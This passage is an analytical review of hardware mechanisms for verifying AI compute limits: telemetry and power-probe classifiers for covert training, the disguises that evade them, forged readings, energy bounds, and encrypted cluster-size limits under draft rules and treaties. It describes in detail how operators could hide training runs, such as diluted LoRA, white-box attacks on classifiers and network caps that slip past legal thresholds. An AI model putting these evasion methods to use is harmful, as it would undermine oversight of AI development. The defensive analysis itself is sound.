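Lists of approved models and restricted frameworks both change how developers work. Automated scanning, which Petrie and Aarne also describe, doesn't require developers to change their software. It infers what a chip is doing from outward signs such as power draw, without reading the weights, data or code. It could therefore also cover the spare chip time that checks on served answers miss. But its result is a statistical judgement, and an operator can try to disguise training as another kind of work.

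Two experiments measured how often such disguises work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used telemetry, the readings that chips already report about themselves. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cables.

### From readings to a verdict

Both detectors are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories after their developers have tuned them on labelled examples. Rahman and Tajdari's works as follows:

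1. Once a second, a monitoring program records nine readings: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data sent and received over the link to the host CPU.
2. The program cuts this stream into overlapping windows, usually 30 seconds long.
3. From each window it calculates 166 summary numbers, known as features.
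4. A random forest turns the features into a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the chip was training.
5. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the verdict is "training".

Most of the features are simple statistics, such as the average, spread, minimum and maximum of each reading. Others describe rhythm, such as autocorrelation, which measures how closely the readings match the same readings shifted by some number of seconds, on a scale from −1 to 1. If a chip repeatedly draws 650 watts for four seconds and then 400 watts for one second, its average is 600 watts and its standard deviation is 100 watts. Its autocorrelation is 1 for a shift of five seconds and −0.25 for a shift of one second. A server that draws a steady 600 watts has the same average but no such rhythm.

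A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the standard deviation of the power exceeds 80 watts, and each path through the questions ends in a classification. The forest contains 400 trees, each built from a different random sample of the examples. The score is roughly the share of trees that classify the input as training.

The version Rahman and Tajdari would deploy has two forests. The first separates AI work from other computing, such as video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. The second separates training from inference without using absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, so an evader can't disguise training just by holding a chip at the levels typical of an inference server.

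The detection threshold depends on who uses the result. A regulator looking for covert training might set it low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider would probably set it high to avoid falsely accusing its customers.

### Why training looks different

The backward pass roughly triples the computation and energy needed for the same amount of text. Memory use tends to rise and fall in a cycle as the chip stores intermediate results and then frees them. When several accelerators share a training run, they exchange gradients at regular points in each step.

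According to Gargiulo and Kulp, the optimizer update leaves the clearest trace, although it accounts for a tiny share of the operations. The chip has to read and rewrite every weight but does little arithmetic with each one. Memory speed therefore limits the update, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle and the current briefly drops.

Arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs per byte moved to or from memory, is not enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari measured it on an H100 for 286 configurations that involved no training, and 101 of them (35%) fell within the range typical of training. Processing a long prompt was especially similar to training because it is the same calculation as the forward pass. A classifier therefore has to rely on how the readings change over time.

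### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs, about 117 hours of GPU time, on nine Nvidia models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre accelerator. There were 867 training runs, 421 of them disguised, and 352 inference runs. The other 185 included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips. They collected the readings through Nvidia's standard management software without measurably slowing the chips.

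They divided the runs into five groups and tested the classifier on each group after building the forest from the other four. It classified 98.2% of the 30-second windows correctly, recognizing 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the other work. Shortening the windows to five seconds barely changed the accuracy.

When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the data and tested the classifier on undisguised runs from that model, accuracy stayed above 99% each time. A regulator might therefore not need fresh recordings for every new chip. But the examples have to come from a range of hardware, because classifiers built only on consumer cards often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

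### Twenty families of disguise

The 98.2% covers disguised runs, but the classifier had usually been trained on other examples of the same disguises. To test it on new ones, Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they invented disguises aimed at the classifier's weaknesses and then retrained it on the results. This produced 20 families of disguise.

For the hardest test, they left one family out of the training data, retrained the classifier on everything else from that round and earlier ones, and measured how much of the missing family it caught. The table groups the families by category and compares these results with those of a classifier trained without any disguised examples.

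| Category of disguise | Caught with no examples of disguises | Caught with examples of other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how hard the chip works | 0–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory | 18% | 98% |
| Imitating other kinds of software | 18–36% | 99–100% |
| Making training resemble inference | 52–100% | 87–100% |
| Combining several methods | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
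| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | not tested | 43–87% |

The averages in the last column hide this variation. The classifier caught 95.2% across the 18 families designed without access to its internal workings, and 92.2% across all 20. These averages weight each family equally, but an evader would choose the disguise that works best. Five families had detection rates below 90%, and the lowest was 42.6%.

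The disguises hardest to detect came from the fifth round, which used white-box attacks, meaning the evader could examine the classifier's internal workings. Some escaped the previous round's classifier up to 94% of the time. The 42.6% result is for a white-box disguise that combines LoRA with a large amount of inference. Rahman and Tajdari call this scenario a disaster for governance, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator.

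After each round, the retrained classifier caught every disguise it had examples of. The paper concludes that the contest favours the defender. The experiment supports this only partly, because the defender always received labelled recordings of the disguises that had just evaded detection. A regulator would have such recordings only for disguises it had already discovered or invented itself.

The multi-GPU results are the strongest, and they matter most for large models. For each of the four families of multi-GPU disguises, a classifier trained on other disguises but none from that family caught at least 99.6% of the runs. But those runs used at most eight GPUs in a single server, while frontier training uses thousands of chips in many servers. Rahman and Tajdari trained models of up to 70 billion parameters, and every disguise used PyTorch, a standard software framework. They note that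 an evader who writes custom kernels might be harder to detect.

### A probe on the power cable

Readings taken once a second can't show what happens inside a training step. In three of the models that Gargiulo and Kulp trained, one full cycle, including the optimizer update, took between 1.06 and 1.24 seconds. They clamped a probe around the cables feeding a single H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second by sensing the magnetic field it produces.

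The dataset contained 930 five-second recordings. Some were of 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three forms of training. The rest were of 25 other kinds of computation. The classifier used 30 features, most of which describe how the signal's power is spread over different frequencies. On models it had no examples of, it distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Labeling every recording "training" would have been 55% accurate.

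Almost all the useful signal lay below 20 kilohertz. Even with a sampling rate 256 times lower, accuracy was about 95%, so a permanent sensor could be much simpler than the laboratory equipment.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of four disguises. Chunking splits the optimizer update into smaller parts, and throttling slows the chip down. Dilution mixes full training with inference, and diluted LoRA mixes LoRA training with inference. On four of the models, they also measured how much each disguise slowed training compared with an ordinary fine-tuning run.

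| Disguise | Caught with no examples of disguises | Caught with examples of the other three | Training speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunked update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

Diluted LoRA was again the hardest to detect. The optimizer update took up only about 1% of each five-second recording, so it hardly affected features calculated over the whole recording. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches recordings labelled as inference for the brief drop in current that an update causes. With this rule, the classifier caught 98–100% of diluted LoRA.

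Gargiulo and Kulp tuned the rule so that it flagged none of the honest recordings in their collection. When they tuned it on some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, the false-alarm rate rose. Honest servers may also produce more misleading signals than this collection contains. Its inference recordings cover only prompt processing, repeated in a loop, without generating answers or pausing between users' requests. The rule also looks for an update on the accelerator. A developer can move that step to the host CPU, and they did not test such a run.

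Their results are better than those for the built-in readings, but the two studies used different chips, models and disguises, so the gap can't be attributed to the probe alone. Gargiulo and Kulp also quote the earlier study's average on unfamiliar disguises as 98.2%, but the correct figure is 92.2%. The 98.2% figure is its accuracy on the whole collection.

The slowdown from a disguise matters as much as the detection rate. Losing 28% of throughput makes a run take 1.4 times as long, and losing 69% makes it take 3.3 times as long. A developer with time to spare might accept either.

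### Forged readings

An operator that can change the readings doesn't need to disguise its training. On an ordinary server, software on the host computer collects the readings, and the operator controls that software. The operator could replay readings from an inference run while the chip trains, and improving the classifier would not help. Rahman acknowledges this problem in *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a Manifund funding request for follow-up work, which mentions weaknesses in Nvidia's software libraries and in the operating system.

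Cloud tenants have less opportunity to do this, because the provider runs the host and collects the readings. The classifier therefore suits an honest provider that wants to check its customers. Rahman and Tajdari list three things that would have to be added before it could work against a dishonest operator:

- a protected path from the sensors to the monitoring program;
- a signature on every reading, made with a key stored in the hardware, along with a fresh random number so that the operator can't reuse old readings;
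- a secure start-up procedure that refuses to load an altered classifier.

Independent measurements would make forgery harder, because an operator would have to keep the GPU's forged figures consistent with the meter on the building's supply. Rahman and Tajdari compared a chip's reported power with readings from a consumer smart plug for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. For ordinary workloads, a rise of 100 watts in the reported figure matched a rise of about 97 watts at the wall. Some disguises also kept the host CPU busy, so the computer drew 180–230 watts beyond the GPU's own consumption instead of the usual 68–80. Only the plug registered this extra power.

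Gargiulo and Kulp's probe does not rely on the operator's software, but the auditor needs physical access to every monitored chip, protection against tampering with the probe, and probably a continuous presence on site. FlexHEG would put the accelerator and the guarantee processor in one sealed enclosure, so a current sensor inside could do the same job without an inspector on site.

### Puzzles for an untrusted chip

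Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that reports from the host and the GPU can't be trusted, so a remote challenger sends the chip puzzles and times the answers. If the chip is busy with other work, the answers arrive late.

Researchers tested four kinds of puzzle, including one that requires a search through many candidate answers at once, one that requires a long chain of calculations that can't be split up, and one that requires large matrix multiplications. On two Nvidia chips, running a language model at the same time delayed all three, and larger models generally caused longer delays. The puzzles have to run continuously, so they used extra power and slowed the legitimate work.

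The fourth puzzle checks memory. The challenger places a 60-gigabyte block of random data in an H100's memory and asks at unpredictable moments for a calculation that needs the whole block. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for something else, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer. The test hardly slows the chip but takes up three-quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100, which leaves an honest operator little room for a model.

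A late answer to a puzzle shows only that the chip was busy or its memory was full. Monfared and colleagues ran the puzzles alongside inference, but they did not try to distinguish inference from training, set formal thresholds, or report error rates. The method might still help enforce a narrower rule, such as one requiring certain chips to stay idle, because any substantial work would then be a violation.

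### How much training the energy bill can hide

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use will remain a reliable sign of training even if evaders learn to fake the other signs. Training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. A developer can shift that consumption around but can't remove it without giving up the weight updates.

The argument depends on the phrase "for the same number of tokens". A power meter doesn't count tokens, so a chip that trains on one token looks the same to it as a chip that processes three tokens of a prompt. To use the energy argument, a regulator also needs to know how much honest work the chips did. Let *E* be the energy measured, *S* the number of tokens served, *e* the least energy that could serve one token and *j* the least energy that could perform one FLOP. The hidden work *H* can then be at most

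*H* ≤ (*E* − *S* · *e*) / *j*.

The 1,000 H100s from the last section serve a 70-billion-parameter model at 700,000 tokens a second. At 700 watts each, they use about 6.0 × 10¹⁰ joules a day. If the chip's rated speed at that power is the best anyone can achieve, serving the tokens needs at least 0.6 × 10¹⁰ joules, which leaves enough energy for at most 7.7 × 10²² FLOP of training a day. Hiding a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore take at least 13 days. The hidden training in the earlier example used 1.7 × 10²² FLOP a day, well within this limit. Energy use limits how much training the provider could hide, but we can't tell from it whether there was any.

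The limit also depends on the number format. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) lists the peak speeds of Nvidia's older A100 as 19.5 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion with 16-bit ones and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. A chip can therefore do very different amounts of arithmetic with the same energy.

Measurement error becomes serious at scale. According to the same paper, Nvidia states an accuracy of ±5% for power readings on two old chip generations and gives none for the A100's total-energy counter. In a cluster of 100,000 H100s, 5% of the energy is what 5,000 chips use. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. Random errors would largely cancel out over so many chips, but an error common to all of them would not. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe can't supply a better total because it detects only changes in the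 current, not its steady level.

Rahman and Tajdari expect the cost of dilution to make it uneconomic at frontier scale. If a developer runs *k* tokens of inference for every token of training, training makes up 3/(3 + *k*) of the computation, or 13% when *k* is 20. At that ratio, a cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about 224 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP of training, compared with 29 days undiluted. The extra computation is expensive if the inference is useless, but a company with millions of users has to run inference anyway, so using it as cover costs much less. With 100,000 chips, the diluted run would take just over two days.

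The classifiers could still catch such a run, since they detected most ordinary dilution in both studies. But the large AI companies, which a training ban would mainly target, have the most cover for disguising training.

### False alarms among honest chips

Suppose a country runs 100,000 chips, all of them on permitted inference. A false-positive rate of 3.06% produces about 3,060 false alarms each time the classifier checks them all. If some chips are secretly training, the share of alarms that are correct is

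*p* · *d* / (*p* · *d* + (1 − *p*) · *f*),

where *p* is the share of chips that are training, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The next table applies this formula to undisguised training, which the classifier catches 98.9% of the time, and to the white-box LoRA disguise, which it catches 42.6% of the time.

| Chips secretly training, out of 100,000 | False alarms | Correct alarms, no disguise | Correct alarms, hardest disguise |
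|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,057 | 99 (3% of all alarms) | 43 (1%) |
| 1,000 | 3,029 | 989 (25%) | 426 (12%) |
| 10,000 | 2,754 | 9,890 (78%) | 4,260 (61%) |

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their classifier's alarms were correct. That was possible because training made up 62% of the runs in their collection. Training should be rare in a country that bans it, so most alarms there would be false.

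The 3.06% false-alarm rate appears to apply to single 30-second windows, and a chip produces 2,880 of those a day. If the errors were random, an honest chip would trigger about 88 alarms a day and a chip using the hardest-to-detect disguise about 1,230. A regulator could easily tell the two apart by counting alarms over a day, so even a weak classifier would be useful.

But the errors are probably not random. If one company's software resembles training, the classifier will flag it repeatedly. In the extreme case, the same 3,060 chips trigger an alarm in every window, and counting alarms doesn't help. The published results don't show whether real errors are closer to this extreme or to random ones. An inspector could visit such a company once and exempt its software, but the exemption would also protect any training that looked similar.

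The real rate might be higher or lower than 3.06%, because Rahman and Tajdari had no recordings of several common kinds of honest work, such as inference for many users at once, large-scale data processing and predictive analytics. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* proposes that publicly funded computing clusters build shared verification infrastructure, starting with the readings chips already provide. These clusters could supply some of the missing recordings.

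A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more training. Cutting the 3,060 false alarms to 10 would require the false-positive rate to fall about 300-fold, to 0.01%. Rahman and Tajdari do not report how much training their classifier would catch at that setting. For now, the method is better suited to choosing which chips an inspector should examine than to stopping chips automatically, because a device that stopped 3% of compliant chips at every check would be unusable.

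### What a proof could cover

A programmer could verify the classifier's code. Let *r* be a window of readings, *φ* the calculation of the features, *F* the forest and *θ* the threshold. The specification would be

the verdict on *r* is "training" if and only if *F*(*φ*(*r*)) ≥ *θ*.

A trained forest is a long but fixed list of comparisons, so this proof should be easier than many in existing verified software. The features need more care because some involve Fourier transforms, which break a signal into frequencies, and a rounding difference can push a feature across a tree's cut-off and change that tree's vote. The specification would therefore have to fix the number format and the order of the calculations. A second theorem, a safety property in Schneider's sense, could state that after a "training" verdict the guarantee processor passes no more work to the chip until someone releases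 it.

Both theorems assume that the readings are authentic, complete and in the right order. Rahman and Tajdari's three hardware protections are meant to ensure this, but the proof would not show whether they work.

Neither theorem guarantees that a "training" verdict is correct. To prove that, a programmer would need a formal definition of training and a mathematical description of how every possible program affects a chip's power, memory and temperature. The classifier's definition of training comes from the labels on its examples. Rahman and Tajdari labelled LoRA runs as training, so the forest tends to flag them. Their list of runs includes no reinforcement learning, so the verdict on a chip generating answers for a reinforcement-learning run would depend on which examples its readings resembled, and the proof would hold either way.

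A different kind of check could support a theorem about the work itself. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) aims to confirm that a model running inference is at least, or at most, as large as its operator claims, using detailed counters of the operations and memory traffic in each kernel. The project's code (sept-usc, *Wave*) searches for a model size that would contradict the claim and still fit the counter readings. If there is none, the claim follows, provided that the readings are authentic and the equations linking size to readings are right. The tests, on three GPU models, included true and false claims that differed from the real size by 25%, and attempts to hide a model's size by splitting its layers into smaller operations.

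A similar search for training would need equations that describe every way of training a model, which is much harder than describing the size of a known type of model. Rahman and Tajdari put the accuracy of Wave's method at 87–93% and its overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so a monitored kernel would take 13 to 54 times as long. At that speed, a guarantee processor could check only occasional samples.

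## Limiting the size of a cluster

A limit on how many chips can work together does not depend on what the chips are computing. To enforce it, a guarantee processor must establish which other chips its accelerator exchanges data with, and how fast. According to Petrie and Aarne, a device could probably determine the number of accelerators involved without any change to the developer's software.

Such a limit could achieve some of what a training ban would. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes high-bandwidth communication between accelerators as a key requirement for training the most advanced systems, and therefore a good place for verification and enforcement. Small clusters would also take much longer to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. At full rated speed, 16 H100s would need two years, compared with under three hours for 100,000.

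### The fixed set

In January 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, proposed a mechanism called the fixed set. As Rahman describes it, a chip could communicate at high bandwidth only with a pre-authorized group of chips, called a pod. For example, a manufacturer might sell chips in pods of 64. A buyer with a thousand of these pods would own 64,000 chips but could not join them into one high-bandwidth cluster.

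Broken chips complicate limits on cluster size. Rahman puts hardware failures in Meta's Llama 3 run at one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a pod of 256 chips would have a failure about every eight days. Many failures need only a repair or a restart, but sometimes the owner has to replace a chip and somebody has to authorize the new one. An owner could report working chips as broken to obtain replacements, so the other chips in the pod would have to stop accepting data from the old chip once its replacement joined.

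Rahman notes that no current hardware has the mechanism, and that manufacturers could add it to existing chips only if those chips already had suitable firmware. Owners could keep connecting chips already in use however they liked until those chips became obsolete.

### Forming an encrypted cluster

FlexHEG would achieve a similar effect with encryption, and the groups could change from one job to the next. Petrie and Aarne describe the process in seven steps:

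1. The developer declares a graph of the network, which states which chip may send data to which. Each chip has a unique identifier.
2. Each guarantee processor reads from the graph the list of chips to which its own accelerator will send data.
3. It obtains a public key for each of these chips. Anyone can use a public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it.
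4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption hardware through which its outgoing data pass.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. Each recipient decrypts the session keys it receives and can check that it has approval to communicate with the senders.
7. It loads the approved session keys into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

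After this, a chip outside the group can't read the group's traffic, because it has no session key. If it sends data to a member, the authentication check fails.

Step 3 has two versions. In the first, the guarantee processor requests permission from an outside authority, which returns the keys with an approval certificate. The request can include limits on bandwidth or time. In the second, the device looks up the keys in a table stored on the device, which the chip's manufacturer would typically supply. Only the first version lets a regulator know which clusters exist.

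Each sender uses a single session key for all its recipients, because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that, since every member holds the other members' session keys, an attacker who breaks into one device can read or forge their transmissions. One broken enclosure could therefore connect a whole group to any number of unlisted chips, bypassing the size limit. Having each device occasionally sign with its private key would make forgery harder but would not stop the attacker from reading the traffic. Some network switches also add up gradients passing between chips, and these switches would need their own guarantee processors.

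Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would use the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting its traffic to the wider network about 0.5%. Current network cards already encrypt up to 800 gigabits a second in dedicated hardware. NVLink on an H100 carries nine times as much, so encrypting the links between racks is much closer to current practice than encrypting the links within a rack. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that Nvidia had suggested its newer Blackwell chips might be able to encrypt NVLink, but had published no details.

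### What the protocol proves about size

Let *Lⱼ* be the list of chips from which chip *j* may accept data. A programmer could prove the following property:

whenever chip *j* accepts high-speed data from chip *i*, *i* is in *Lⱼ*.

A limit on cluster size is a safety property, and each device can enforce it from its own history. A proof that the limit holds would assume that nobody can extract the keys, that the table of public keys is genuine, and that every fast link passes through the guarantee processor.

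The regulator wants no more than *N* chips to work on one model. Limiting each chip's list of permitted peers to *N* entries does not ensure this, because the lists can overlap. One standard way to add up gradients passes partial sums around a ring, so each chip exchanges data only with its two neighbours. A developer could arrange 100,000 chips in a ring and give each a list with two entries. Every chip would comply with a limit of 16, but all 100,000 would train one model.

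The programmer can close this gap with three conditions:

- a declared graph may contain at most *N* chips;
- a device accepts high-speed data only from devices working under the same graph, which it can check by comparing hashes;
- a device may switch to another graph only after a restart that clears its memory.

The proof is again by induction. When a chip joins a group, its memory contains no data from other chips, and everything that later arrives over a fast link comes from a member of the same group. The high-speed data in its memory therefore always originates on at most *N* chips. Without the third condition, chips could carry results from one group to the next. With groups of 16, a single chip's memory could contain contributions from 256 chips after two rounds of regrouping and from 65,536 after four.

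This theorem is much closer to the regulator's rule, but it covers only fast links. Two groups could still exchange weights through ordinary storage or over the internet. Rahman expects a fixed set to block the communication that low-communication training needs. That is doubtful if the mechanism restricts only high-bandwidth links, because these training methods can work with less than 100 megabits a second, a thousandth of the network speed in Executive Order 14110's definition of a cluster.

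A low limit on the rate of outgoing data might work better. In the earlier example, 1,000 H100s served 700,000 tokens a second. A group of 16 would produce about 11,000 tokens a second, or roughly 0.4 megabits a second of plain text at four bytes per token. Rahman's simulated training runs need up to 40 megabits a second at each site. A device that let each group send out 1 megabit a second would allow the text through and cut the rate available for training to a fortieth of that. The group could still load a new model, because the limit would apply only to outgoing data. But a service that produces images or video would need a higher limit, and a developer could further compress the data exchanged during training or synchronize less often.

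### Legal definitions of a cluster

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large computing clusters as well as large training runs. Its definition covered machines in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training, about 101,000 H100s. The machines also had to be "transitively connected" by a data-centre network faster than 100 gigabits a second. The ring of 100,000 chips counts as one cluster under this definition, because data can reach any chip from any other through a chain of fast links.

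In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule to carry out the order. The rule raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. Companies would have reported each quarter on any cluster they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. The order ended in January 2025.

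The draft treaty would require registration and monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or 15.84 PFLOP/s (1 PFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second). This limit is about 6,300 times lower than the American one. The table applies the three definitions to some hypothetical clusters.

| Cluster | Executive order | Proposed rule | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 H100s in one data centre, linked at 200 Gbit/s | covered | not covered | covered |
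| 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres, all linked at 400 Gbit/s | not covered at 16 bits | probably covered | covered |
| 60,000 H100s in one data centre, linked at 400 Gbit/s | depends on number format | depends on number format | covered |
| 17 H100s in one data centre, linked at 400 Gbit/s | not covered | not covered | covered |

The third row is uncertain because neither American text specifies a number format. The 60,000 H100s reach 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second at 16 bits and 1.2 × 10²⁰ at 8 bits. The proposed rule did specify that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and that companies have to leave out the higher speeds chips can reach when many of the numbers are zero.

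The second row depends on the wording of the proposed rule. Its introduction refers to "networking" above 300 gigabits a second, but the regulation itself refers to "data center networking". A company could argue that a cable between two data centres is not data-centre networking. A specification based on the introduction would therefore differ from one based on the regulation.

Data centre owners can also design their networks to avoid a network test. For example, a data centre with 1,400 of Nvidia's NVL72 racks has about 100,000 accelerators and can perform 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If the owner capped the links between racks at 290 gigabits a second, each rack would be a separate cluster under the proposed rule, about 600 times below the threshold. The cap would slow training somewhat, but 290 gigabits a second is still fast. The owner might lose little speed, because the rule does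 not specify whether the 300 gigabits apply to each cable or to all of a machine's cables together.

These definitions describe how machines are wired, whereas a flexHEG list describes which machines may exchange data. A cloud provider may connect servers used by thousands of customers to one fast network, even though no customer ever uses more than eight chips. A legal definition based on wiring treats this as one huge cluster. FlexHEG lists would describe the same network as thousands of small groups.

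### Speed and memory

A limit stated only in operations a second favours chips with a lot of memory for their speed. At 16 bits, fifty of the older A100 chips reach

50 × 0.312 = 15.6 PFLOP/s,

which is just under the draft treaty's limit of 15.84. With 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory each, they hold 4,000 gigabytes in total. Sixteen H100s are about as fast together but hold only 1,280 gigabytes. The table uses Rahman's figures for groups that don't exceed the limit. The GH200 is an Nvidia chip with more memory than the H100, Huawei makes the Ascend 910B, and Google makes the TPU v6e.

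| Group of chips | Speed at 16 bits (PFLOP/s) | High-bandwidth memory (GB) | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100 | 15.84 | 1,280 | $400,000 |
| 16 GH200 | 15.84 | 2,304 | $448,000 |
| 50 A100 | 15.60 | 4,000 | $350,000 |
| 49 Ascend 910B | 15.68 | 3,136 | $784,000 |
| 17 TPU v6e | 15.61 | 544 | $425,000 |

The A100s are the cheapest group in the table and have the most memory. A group that trains a model has to store the gradients and the optimizer's state as well as the weights, which takes roughly 14 to 17 bytes per parameter in Rahman's simulations. A group with more memory can therefore train a larger model, which suits a developer splitting a run across many unregistered groups.

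Rahman proposes adding a second threshold, so that a cluster would have to be registered if it exceeded 16 H100s in either speed or memory. For a group of chips *G*, with *vᵢ* for a chip's speed and *mᵢ* for its high-bandwidth memory, an unregistered group would have to satisfy both

Σ *vᵢ* ≤ 15.84 PFLOP/s and Σ *mᵢ* ≤ 1,280 GB.

A guarantee processor could check this easily, because both numbers are fixed for each type of chip. A group of A100s would have to shrink from 50 chips to 16, which have a combined speed of 5 PFLOP/s. Rahman estimates that the largest model a group could train by itself would fall from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer hiding a run would need about five times as many groups to produce a model of the same quality, and a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly 50% more.

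These estimates come from a simulation that assumes an internet connection of 100 megabits a second. At 300 megabits a second, the cheapest way to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the simulation is with groups of 16 H100s, which pass both tests, although the resulting model is smaller and of lower quality. The memory threshold would not make evasion impossible, but Rahman presents it as a way to make evasion more expensive and easier to discover, since more groups need more staff and sites.

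The threshold counts only high-bandwidth memory, so it leaves out rendering farms, whose chips use ordinary graphics memory. Rahman intends this exemption, but it would also cover a developer who trained on such chips. In one place, the paper also describes the clusters that would need registration as having 4,000 gigabytes or more, over three times the proposed threshold. A specification based only on that passage would let a group of 49 A100s, with 3,920 gigabytes, go unregistered.

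### A draft export rule in 2026

In March 2026 American officials considered making software-enforced cluster limits a condition for exports. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that a draft rule could require a licence even for installations of fewer than 1,000 AI chips. To qualify for an exemption, the exporter would have to monitor the chips, and the buyer would have to agree to use software that prevented them from being linked with others into a cluster.

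The condition as reported has two possible meanings. If no chip may connect to any other chip, the chips would be useless for many ordinary purposes. A buyer of H100s could not, for example, run the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples at 16 bits, because its weights take up 140 gigabytes and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. If the chips may connect to each other but not to chips outside the shipment, a buyer of 999 H100s could build a cluster 62 times the draft treaty's limit. A training run on all of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days at full speed.

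The lock also would not have stopped a determined buyer, because it was software running on servers that the buyer would control. Petrie and Aarne point out that software is easy to modify or replace, whereas a chip with secure boot runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. The exporter's monitoring might reveal that the software had been removed, unless the buyer could also interfere with the monitoring.

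Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, told Reuters that the rule could help address the diversion of chips to China, but that its licence requirements were too broad. A commentary published by Fudan University in Shanghai argued that the exemption only appeared to make small purchases easier, and would in practice bring scattered buyers of small numbers of chips under American supervision.

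The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026. According to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, an American official called the earlier discussions preliminary, and a former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration about how to achieve AI supremacy while protecting national security.

### Large clusters that only run models

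Companies buy large clusters to serve customers as well as to train models, and the standard products far exceed the draft treaty's limit. An NVL72 rack performs 162 PFLOP/s, ten times the limit. Huawei's CloudMatrix, with 384 chips, reaches 230 PFLOP/s, and Google's largest TPU v5p pod, with 8,960 chips, reaches about 4,100 PFLOP/s.

Rahman expects the thresholds to affect few ordinary users, because research workstations and servers with eight H100s fall well below them. But a server with eight of the accelerators used in an NVL72 rack would exceed both thresholds. Each accelerator performs 2.25 PFLOP/s and has 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so eight reach 18 PFLOP/s and 1,536 gigabytes. Under the treaty, the server's owner would have to register it and accept monitoring. If a device enforced the limit by refusing connections, the server could use only six of its chips together,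 since seven would exceed the memory threshold with 1,344 gigabytes.

Many inference services could run on small groups of chips. A copy of the 70-billion-parameter model fits on two H100s, so 1,000 H100s could serve many users by running 500 copies, which need no fast link between them because they never exchange data. A cluster limit therefore harms inference less than it harms training.

The largest models are an exception. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, which requires the memory of 13 H100s. A group of 16 would have 280 gigabytes left for the caches of everyone using the model at once, and a model with two trillion parameters would not fit. A limit of this size would also restrict which finished models a company could run at a normal speed.

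Some operators also use one set of chips to read prompts and another to write answers, because the two tasks put different demands on the hardware. The first set then has to send its cache to the second. In a typical 70-billion-parameter model, the cache is about a third of a megabyte per token, so a 10,000-token document produces around 3.3 gigabytes. Sending this takes about 26 milliseconds at 128 gigabytes a second, but 26 seconds at 1 gigabit a second. Operators would have to put both sets in the same group or stop dividing the work.

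A regulator could approve larger groups for companies that accept other checks, such as recomputation of a sample of their answers. The version of encrypted cluster formation that requires an outside authority's permission would allow this, but every large cluster would then depend on the authority's approval service. At Meta's failure rate, a cluster of 1,000 chips would have a hardware fault about every 50 hours. If the operator had to replace a chip while the service was slow or offline, the rest of the cluster might have to wait. To avoid this, the authority could approve spare chips in advance, but the device would then have to keep the spares out of the group until a working chip left it.

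## Splitting one training run across sites and accounts

A limit on cluster size leaves open what several small clusters can do together. Suppose a developer owns groups of chips in many different towns, each just below the size that the draft treaty would require it to register, and trains one model on all of them. Let *cᵢ* be the number of FLOP that site *i* spends on the model, and *L* the cap. A guarantee processor at each site can enforce

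*cᵢ* ≤ *L*,

and a programmer can prove that it does. But the regulator wants

*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *cₙ* ≤ *L*.

With *n* sites, the property that the programmer proved allows a total of up to *nL*.

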